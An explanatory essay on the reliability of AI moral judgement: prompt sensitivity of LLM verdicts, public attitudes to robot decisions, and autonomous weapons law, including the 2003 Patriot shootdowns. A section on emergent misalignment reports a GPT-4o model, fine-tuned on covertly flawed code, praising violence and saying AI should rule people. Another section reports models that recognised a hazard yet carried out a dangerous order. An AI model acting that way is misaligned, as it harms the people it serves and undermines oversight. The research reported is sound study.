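Small changes to a question can alter a model's moral verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences could not be upheld.

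The largest of the recent stability studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions meant to keep the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of these and agreed that all 100 did. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers compared each answer with that model's usual verdict on the original post.

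| Change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface detail | Different weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Third person instead of first | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | In the system message, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
| No request for a verdict | The post alone | 55.0% |

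Some of this is noise, since the models sometimes answer the same text differently. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times, at least one verdict differed in 8.3% of cases, and they conclude that the effect of surface changes is largely noise. However, that figure slightly overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new answer has to differ from the usual verdict. Measured in the same way as the surface changes, the noise is probably about 3–6%, so surface details seem to have a small effect.

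The bottom three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 original posts, chosen to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. This sample has more contested cases than the full set, so the effect of the instructions looks larger than it would over all the posts. The 55% is also uncertain because another model had to convert free-form advice into a verdict, and two people who did this by hand agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the share of answers that blamed the narrator clearly fell when nobody asked for a verdict, from 38.2% to 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. A company that tested its chatbot with forced choices could badly overestimate how often the chatbot tells users they are wrong.

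One post came from a man who had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." They intended the new sentence to favor him, but three of the models now blamed him.

Some changes of verdict are reasonable. A careful person might judge a first-person account differently from a third-person one, because the first gives one side of a quarrel and the second may read as established fact. If many friends say that somebody overreacted, that is weak evidence that he did. The surface changes and the position of the instructions are better tests, because neither gives the model evidence about who was at fault.

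Other studies have applied pressure over several turns. In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) start with harmless requests, such as how to resolve a dispute at work fairly. They then add a deadline, a friend who is involved in the dispute and a manager who expects support for that friend. They score each reply for toxic language, unsafe advice and failures to refuse. The three models they name, LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, differed substantially in how well they withstood the pressure, and some of the deterioration did not appear in single-question tests. A robot that works in one family's home encounters this kind of pressure more often than isolated dilemmas from strangers.

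### Fixed rhetoric and changing verdicts

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results, because it found models to be almost unnaturally consistent. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They had other models classify the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In the lowest stages, people want to avoid punishment or serve their own interests. At stage 4, where about half of adults are, people appeal to law and social order. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles such as human rights.

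Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's. Each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and asking it to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded who was to blame when the same dilemma was worded differently, while Kasat and colleagues recorded the style of the justification across different dilemmas. A model could tell the man with the anxious girlfriend that he was wrong because he failed to respect her autonomy. If the dilemma were reworded, it could tell him that no one was wrong, because he acted out of concern for her dignity and welfare. A judge would probably put both answers at stage 5 or 6. A user who knows that a model always appeals to autonomy and dignity therefore can't predict what it will decide.

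Kasat and colleagues also report *moral decoupling*, in which a model gives a high-stage justification for a choice that the researchers associate with a lower stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Across all the models, though, justifications and choices broadly agreed. The stage of a choice is debatable, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same theft from a pharmacy with reasons from any stage. Decoupling would be clearer if a model said that lying was always wrong and then recommended a lie.

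Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions more like that one. They asked three small models (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) to apply a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, to three versions of the same scenario. They then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The proportion of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some apparent contradictions may be reasonable distinctions, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions. The models were also far from the strongest available.

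Models also switch between ethical theories within one answer. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on everyday moral questions, which they reasoned about in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five theories. The theory with the most points changed in 55.4–57.7% of moves from one step to the next and stayed the same throughout in only 16.4–17.8% of answers.

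A single step usually drew on several theories at once, and the leading theory most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a change of emphasis could count as a switch. Still, the models were only slightly steadier than random choice. Picking one of three theories at random at each step would produce a change in 67% of moves between steps and the same theory throughout in 3.7% of answers.

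In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues found that six OpenAI models matched the reference answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned step by step with a free choice of moral theories, but 53.4% of the time when they were required to use a single theory. Switching theories has a drawback, however, because answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

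The evidence is mixed on whether models depend less on the wording of a dilemma when they work through it before answering. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by seven points, but only when the models could choose their theories freely. In Kasat and colleagues' tests, the large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, had the smallest gap between their justifications and their choices.

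Reasoning models did not give steadier verdicts. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran four of them on 1,200 of their texts, 19.4% of the verdicts changed with the arrangement of the instructions. The rate ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B, which often interrupted its reasoning with "but wait". On dilemmas where models always checked their conclusions, verdicts agreed across the arrangements 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on dilemmas where they never did. The models tended to check on the same dilemmas, so it is more likely that hard cases cause both the checking and the instability than that checking causes instability.

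Training can also make a model's answers more consistent without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency by reversing the order of the options in 1,267 scenarios, and validity partly by whether a model sides with the narrator in 1,391 requests for advice. Models trained on moral arguments they had scored themselves became decisive but "pliable". A robot using such a model would give the same answer whichever option came first, but a user could still persuade it to give the wrong one.

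The newest models in the studies of rewording, justification and switching, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Companies have since released several more capable models, so the figures should not be read as rates for current ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) shows that such work is cheap to update. It compares quick answers with extended reasoning in five models, including a version of Alibaba's more recent Qwen3.5. The experiment used 3,000 requests, took about an hour and cost roughly $30. At that price, a company could repeat a stability test every time it changed its model.

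### A verdict that changes one time in ten

Suppose a language model controls a care robot, and a patient refuses a vitamin tablet every day for a month. The right response is to accept the refusal. The robot describes the scene to the model in slightly different words each day, and the model gives the wrong verdict for 10% of wordings. If the days are independent, the chance that all 30 verdicts are correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. On average, the robot would override the patient about three times a month, even though her behaviour stayed the same.

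The designer could have the model judge five wordings each day and follow the majority. The chance that at least three are wrong is 0.9%, and the chance of a month without errors rises to 77%. But this works only if the 10% applies to every situation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases, so the 10% could be an average over very different situations.

| Where the 10% comes from | Chance of a faultless month with one wording | With a majority of five |
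|---|---|---|
| Every situation goes wrong in 10% of wordings | 4% | 77% |
| One situation in five goes wrong in half of wordings, and the rest never do | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, 80% of patients get a month without errors. Voting doesn't help the others, because each verdict is as random as a coin toss, and so is the majority of five. The robot could do better by calling a nurse when its five verdicts disagree. In the ambiguous situations, the verdicts would disagree about 94% of the time, so the nurse would get nearly all the difficult cases. In the first row, she would get about 41% of all cases, most of them unnecessarily.

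A fixed rule, such as never pressing a competent adult about vitamins, would lead to the same decision however the case was worded. For this patient, it would be more reliable than the model, but it would be worse for a patient whose vitamin bottle contained a heart drug by mistake. A perfectly stable model could also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

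All these tests apply only to the version of a model that researchers tested. Companies often train a finished model further for a particular job, which is called *fine-tuning*, and this can change its moral behaviour in matters unrelated to the job. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples did not discuss ethics in general, but afterwards the model sometimes praised violence or said that AI should rule over people.

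The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and about 6% of the time on a wider set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on that version learned to write the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

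This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that fine-tuning on concealed sabotage strengthens a malicious one. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features that fit this account, and reversed much of the misalignment with a few hundred harmless examples.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why some questions produce much worse answers than others after the narrow training. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated test questions, which helps to explain how the effect spreads. None of the learning schedules they tried taught the narrow task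 equally well while clearly preserving the model's broader behaviour.

The main consequence for reliability is that a language model's moral test results can't be relied on after somebody retrains it. An engineer who edits one of GenEth's clauses can work out which choices will change, but a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own records has no such way to predict the effects. It would have to repeat the tests, including those on subjects that don't appear in its records. The 20% rate shows that fine-tuning can have a large effect, but it is not an estimate of what ordinary fine-tuning does, since the hospital's records are unlikely to resemble deliberately sabotaged code.

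### From answers to actions

Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and say that current models understand much more than their behaviour reflects. They see this partly as an opportunity, since a model that can recognise a bad action could help train another not to take it. This gap also means that a good essay about patient autonomy is weak evidence that a robot will respect that autonomy. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes older research in which the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 stated did not predict even their written judgements of particular cases.

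A written dilemma also makes it clear that there is a moral question, usually gives the options, and sets no time limit. A robot tidying a bedroom has to notice for itself that the pill on the floor is yesterday's missed dose. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot would judge 95% of such cases correctly once it noticed them, but notices only 60%. It would get at most 57% right for the right reason, yet score 95% on a text test. Only five of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed used anything other than text.

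Researchers could measure the gap between what a model says and what it does by giving it the same situation twice, once as a question and once as a task that doesn't mention ethics. In the household tests described earlier, some models recognized a hazard but carried out the dangerous order anyway. Asking only about the hazard would not have revealed this. Investigators can also compare what models say they would do with the records left by software agents that already send messages and change files for their users.

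## What people expect of machines that make moral decisions

A record of a software agent's actions shows how it behaves, but not whether the people around it expected that behaviour. Psychologists have used experiments and polls to study how people judge machines in moral situations. The results show what people expect of machines and will accept from them. They aren't evidence of how machines behave, because nearly every machine in these studies is imaginary.

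### The repairman and the robot

In 2015, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published the first experiments to compare people's moral judgements of a human and a robot in the same dilemma. The 316 participants read about a coal mine train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall with four miners aboard. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot, depending on the version, is inspecting the rails and can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants judged the options, then learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

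People expected the robot to switch the train more strongly than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for not switching it. Most thought the repairman was allowed to switch the train too, but they blamed him more for switching it than for doing nothing. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), researchers who later ran more than 80 experiments concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

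Later work has weakened the evidence for the difference in expectations. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) revisited the first of the 2015 experiments, which had 127 participants. In it, 73.5% thought the robot could permissibly switch the train and 65.4% thought the repairman could, a gap that could be due to chance. They then gave people in Japan and the United States a harder version of the story, in which saving the four means opening a chute that drops a worker to his death.

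| Judgement in the chute story | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who thought opening the chute permissible | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japanese who thought opening the chute permissible | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Average blame for opening it, both countries | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Average blame for not opening it, both countries | 14.3 | 23.7 |

Only the Japanese participants gave the robot more permission than they gave the human. The difference in blame for doing nothing appeared in both countries, but it was not statistically significant in the American sample. An earlier Japanese study did not find the pattern, although it used different methods.

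The table also contradicts part of an earlier result. Malle and Scheutz reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that people blame robots more for inaction than for action, but here people blamed both the robot and the human more for acting. The narrower finding that has lasted is that people excuse inaction more readily in a human than in a robot. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine themselves in the human's position and find reasons for his choice, but struggle to do this for a robot.

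These averages exclude participants who rejected the idea of judging a robot morally or who blamed its designers instead. They made up 25.1% of the Americans who read about the robot and 18.7% of the Japanese. If they had all given the robot no blame, its average blame for doing nothing would have been about 19 instead of 23.7, and the gap with the human would have shrunk by about half. The result therefore describes people who are willing to blame a robot.

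### Expectations that depend on the story

The difference changes or disappears in other situations. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, studied a choice between launching a strike on a terrorist, which endangers a child, and cancelling it, which risks an attack. People applied the same norms to humans and machines but blamed them differently. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either.

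Studies of road accidents conflict too. Participants in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes, but in another experiment people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human for an equally serious crash. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was human or machine. Small details of wording can also change the results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, an asymmetry between good and bad consequences reversed after the researchers removed descriptions of mental states from their stories and clarified the question.

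For designers, the most useful recent result is that fewer people accept a robot's decision when told that engineers programmed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine story to 1,002 Americans. The share who thought it permissible to switch the train was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. It fell to 61.8% when the story added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In a fourth version, 62.9% thought it permissible for the engineers to program the robot to switch the train.

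Some comparisons between versions narrowly missed statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, engineers who program a robot to make the decisions people approve of may lose that approval after an accident, when people ask who programmed it. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a sacrifice as a tragic exception but object to making it a standing policy, or that they may object to giving a machine such a task at all.

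Copying human conduct doesn't guarantee that a robot will meet expectations either. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences are identical. Yet they accept it when either one disobeys an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. A robot that imitated an excellent nurse in every respect would therefore meet people's expectations when it disobeyed such an order but shock them when it medicated a patient by force.

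### Aversion to machines that decide

The mine experiments concern what a machine should do once it is in charge, while *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) examines whether it should be in charge at all. In each of the paper's first four studies, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about a decision made by either a human or a computer, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job.

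| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The surgery and drone stories described the human as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which encourages the answer the researchers predicted. But when they repeated the drone study without those descriptions, the scores were almost the same (2.77 and 1.65). The aversion also persisted in later studies where the decision turned out well, so it isn't only a reaction to failure. In the surgery story, even the doctor scored below the midpoint of the scale. Many participants may have disliked anyone making that choice without the child's parents, whom the hospital could not reach.

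Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they believe machines can neither fully think nor feel. People who saw less of a mind in the computer found its decisions less acceptable, but this is a correlation, and people who dislike a machine's decision may rate its mind lower as a result. In another study, making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion, which suggests that a perceived lack of feeling is not the main cause. Presenting the machine as more expert reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made its advantage especially obvious.

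### Why people like a machine's moral advice

Experiments with language models seem to show the opposite. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. The participants did not know which explanations came from people and which from GPT-4, and they rated GPT-4's higher on nearly every measure, including trustworthiness. When then asked to pick out GPT-4's explanations, the participants did better than chance, possibly because those explanations seemed too good.

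Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

Both sets of findings can be true because the participants answered different questions. Aharoni's and Dillion's participants rated a piece of writing, whereas Bigman and Gray's judged whether a machine should have the power to decide. Bigman and Gray's seventh study supports this explanation, because people objected less when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. The stakes also differed, since most letters to an advice column are not about life-or-death decisions.

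To give good advice, a robot may also have to choose whose expectations to meet. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) considers a robot advising a human colleague in a trolley problem. The robot could recommend doing nothing, since people would often blame the colleague less for that, or it could recommend the action people would expect of a robot, though the colleague may then take the blame.

High ratings also don't show that the advice is right, since a language model can defend opposite verdicts equally well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a care robot makes the wrong decision in 10% of cases, and a nurse reviews half its decisions and catches every error she reviews. Errors then reach patients in 5% of cases. If the robot starts to explain itself so convincingly that she reviews only one decision in ten, errors reach patients in 9% of cases, so the ward becomes less reliable even though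 the robot's error rate hasn't changed.

Malle and Scheutz suggested in 2015 that a robot may have to communicate that it cares about certain outcomes before people will trust and accept it. This gives designers a reason to program robots to say they care. Such statements would help if the robot's decisions reflected the same concern, but a programmer can add them without changing the decisions.

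### Following a machine that is wrong

To measure *overtrust*, or relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, researchers have watched what people do when the machine is wrong. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had seen it perform badly as a guide a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

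The robot didn't use any moral language, so moral eloquence can't explain the result. The volunteers may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put the robot there for emergencies, or that the danger wasn't real.

Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They showed 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind themselves. Participants' judgements shifted toward the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. If a chatbot's answer depends on how a question is worded, the wording can therefore affect the user's judgement too.

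In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people followed advice about as readily whether or not it came with an argument. This is evidence against the worry that persuasive reasoning misleads people. They may welcome any answer that gets them out of a dilemma, in which case making a robot less eloquent would not help much.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied overtrust in robots during simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants briefly saw images, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their initial decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

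Whether deferring to a robot does harm depends on how accurate the robot is. As an invented example, suppose a person identifies 70% of targets correctly, gives way to the robot in 60% of disagreements, and makes errors independently of the robot's. The person's accuracy falls to 58% if the robot answers at random and rises to 82% if the robot is right 90% of the time. People therefore need to defer less to a less accurate robot, but the volunteers in the smoke who had watched their guide fail did not defer less to it.

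### Polls on autonomous weapons

Ipsos carried out the best-known international poll on autonomous weapons for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. In late 2020, it questioned about 19,000 adults in 28 countries. It distinguished such weapons from existing drones, whose targets people select, and asked, "How do you feel about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war?" Overall, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest were unsure. Opposition reached 76% in Sweden, but in India supporters outnumbered opponents. Two years earlier, Ipsos had also found 61% opposed across 26 countries.

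The poll predates ChatGPT and most of the drone warfare in Ukraine, so opinion may have changed since. Its question also didn't specify how accurate the weapons were or what an army would use instead. Horowitz showed in 2016 that such details affect support. In his survey experiments, Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect US forces, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups might develop them too.

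Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues (2024) found that Americans' attitudes toward autonomous weapons also depended significantly on whether they believed these weapons made more or fewer errors than weapons under human control. There was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. In the Ipsos poll, by contrast, two-thirds of opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, an objection that it seems better accuracy could not remove. Some may hold that view firmly, while others who give this reason might still accept a weapon that spared more civilians. Researchers can describe a weapon as more accurate in a survey, but finding out whether it is requires tests and experience in war.

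## Autonomous weapons in testing, use and law

For decades, some weapons have selected and attacked targets without further human intervention. Warships carry guns that track and fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and with an operator who watches and can intervene. The ICRC also counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, because a sensor sets off the explosion. None of these weapons weighs moral considerations, so their safety depends on what they can detect and where people put them.

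In Ukraine, some drones can lock on to a target the operator has picked and finish the attack alone, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not count a drone as autonomous merely because it can do this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but this covers all drones, including those a pilot steers all the way.

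There is little public evidence of fully autonomous attacks on people. The best-known claim comes from a United Nations panel on Libya, which reported in 2021 on drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel called this a "fire, forget and find" capability, in a passage reproduced in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The passage describes what the drones could do but doesn't establish that one selected and killed a person. The UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of "killer robots" by August 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

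This lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. A drone may be able to fly both with and without an operator's approval, and its wreckage may not show which mode it was in. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in a particular attack. Without that information, outsiders can't calculate how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong target.

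### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators have published much more about the Patriot, an American air-defence system that partly automates the decision to fire. Its computer classifies the objects that its radar tracks. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed its pilot, Kevin Main, and its navigator, David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry and press accounts of its findings give this sequence:

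1. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base, as The Register (2004) relates. Its "identification friend or foe" device (IFF), which answers coded radio queries, had failed. A press account in the AI Incident Database says that a power failure had also disabled the warning light, so the crew didn't know.
2. Main began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. He was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time.
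3. The aircraft's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
4. The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer. It could not receive a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used either, because nobody had loaded the necessary settings, according to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*.
5. The crew fired. The UK Ministry of Defence says that they complied with their rules of engagement for self-defence, and that neither airman had started to eject.

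FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working without its usual communications link to headquarters. People still made the decision to fire.

A British minister told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). The table sorts the causes by the stage at which a machine's conduct can go wrong.

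| Stage | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The rules let the crew fire at anything that met very broad criteria | Criteria based on the weapons Iraq had |
| Perception | The IFF failed, and the battery lacked codes and a full picture of the airspace | A working warning light, the codes, a link to headquarters |
| Judgement | The crew accepted the computer's classification | Training on false alarms, or a rule to wait |
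| Execution | Nothing, since the missile hit what the crew aimed at | Nothing |

The criteria were broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter. According to SpaceWar, the system also had no Iraq-specific data indicating that such an attack was unlikely when no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

Suppose, for illustration, that the criteria catch every missile but also wrongly flag one aircraft in 100. If one track in 1,000 is a missile, about 9% of alarms are real. If enemy aircraft are staying on the ground and only one track in 100,000 is a missile, about 0.1% are real. The alarm looks the same on the screen in both cases. A US advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

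Moral reasoning based on the computer's classification of the Tornado as an incoming missile would probably not have saved the aircraft. Such a missile is a lawful target with nobody on board, and destroying it protects the crew on the ground. Neither Arkin's ethical governor nor a conscientious person who believed the screen would have had reason to block the launch.

A reasoner that received a probability instead of a label might have done better. Suppose a real missile would kill three people at the battery, and a friendly aircraft carries two. If the chance that the track is a missile is *p*, holding fire results in 3*p* deaths on average and firing results in 2(1 − *p*). Firing is better only if *p* is above 40%. At 9%, firing results in 1.82 deaths on average and holding fire results in 0.27. The moral part of this calculation is trivial compared with estimating *p*, which is difficult.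 Engineers could have obtained the same result by tightening the criteria.

They could also have required the crew to wait. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, so a sensible rule would still depend on how often real missiles come.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The two cases suggest that a human operator is not a sufficient safeguard, because an operator who has a minute to decide and only the computer's information adds little independent judgement.

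### What the law asks of an attacker

Patriot crews mostly have to decide whether something in the sky is hostile. Weapons that attack targets on the ground face more complicated questions, because the laws of war impose several duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack:

- *Distinction.* Attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected. One who steals them to help the enemy can lose that protection while doing so.
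- *Sparing the defenceless.* Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering, or who is helpless because of wounds or sickness. Surrender has no single agreed signal. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk.
- *Proportionality.* The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.
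- *Precautions.* Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and must cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

A sensor can measure heat, shape and movement, but these duties also depend on intentions and circumstances. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down his weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Their movements could look similar to a sensor, but only the second soldier is a lawful target. A truck's status can change within a day if it carries troops to the front and then carries refugees. Tanks and warships are easier to classify because they are military by nature and their status rarely changes.

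Unlike a rifleman, who decides about a target he can see, someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what will trigger it, or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

This is why it wants limits on area and duration. Suppose civilian trucks matching the weapon's target profile pass through the area at random, one every 50 hours on average. The chance that at least one appears is about 2% in the first hour, 38% in a day and 97% in a week. If doubling the area doubles the traffic, the chance for one day rises to about 62%, with no change to the weapon's software.

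### Why the Red Cross wants unpredictable weapons banned

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, restrict those aimed at objects, and ban any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its argument for the last of these runs as follows:

1. The law already bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
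2. To direct a weapon or limit its effects, the user has to be able to anticipate what it will do.
3. With some weapons, the user cannot do this. Examples are weapons that keep learning after activation, and complex swarms whose behaviour emerges from interactions between their members.
4. So using such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing", and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

Whether the second step holds depends on how much detail the user must anticipate. An artillery officer can predict how shells will scatter but not exactly where each will land, and the law permits artillery. A defender of learning weapons could argue that a measured error rate is the same kind of knowledge. If an opaque weapon hit the wrong kind of object once in 10,000 attacks and one with readable rules did so once in 100, it would seem perverse to ban the opaque weapon and keep the other.

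One reply is that shells scatter around a point somebody chose, whereas an autonomous weapon can misidentify what it is attacking. An enemy will also try to make it fail, and the ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. If an enemy discovers that a certain pattern of paint makes the weapon attack ambulances, they can use it repeatedly, and the measured error rate is then a poor guide to how often the weapon will err. An enemy can exploit readable rules too, but engineers can at least find the faulty rule.

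Under the ICRC's test, whether moral reasoning would make a weapon more acceptable depends on what the reasoning controls. A module that could only veto attacks would not add to the strikes a commander must foresee. It could make matters worse only indirectly, for instance if commanders trusted it and relaxed their other precautions. A module that chose targets by weighing the context might be right more often, but the commander would find it harder to foresee what it would attack.

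The Red Cross's objection to autonomous weapons aimed at people would apply even if the weapons made no errors. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told reporters that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology", according to KPBS's *Killer robots*. She also said that the commander remains accountable for the use of force. She was describing legal accountability, whereas Sparrow's responsibility gap concerns whether holding the commander accountable would be fair.

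### How autonomy could reduce civilian harm

The United States argued the opposing case in a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks. It said that automatic target recognition could make strikes more accurate, that munitions could deactivate themselves instead of lying in fields for years, and that machines could reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence.

The point about self-defence applies to the Tornado. The battery's crew had a minute to protect their own lives. If the battery had been unmanned, a mistaken decision to wait would have meant losing a radar, and no plausible value of *p* would have justified risking the airmen, unless losing the radar exposed other people to attack. This advantage comes from taking people out of danger and requires no moral reasoning in the machine. But commanders would have to accept losing expensive equipment, and they may be unwilling to.

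The Convention on Cluster Munitions supports the argument about accuracy. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs but exempts some with fewer than ten. Among other conditions, each bomb in an exempt weapon must detect and engage a single target object and have electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. The states that wrote this exemption treated a munition that finds its own target as less dangerous than one that explodes wherever it falls.

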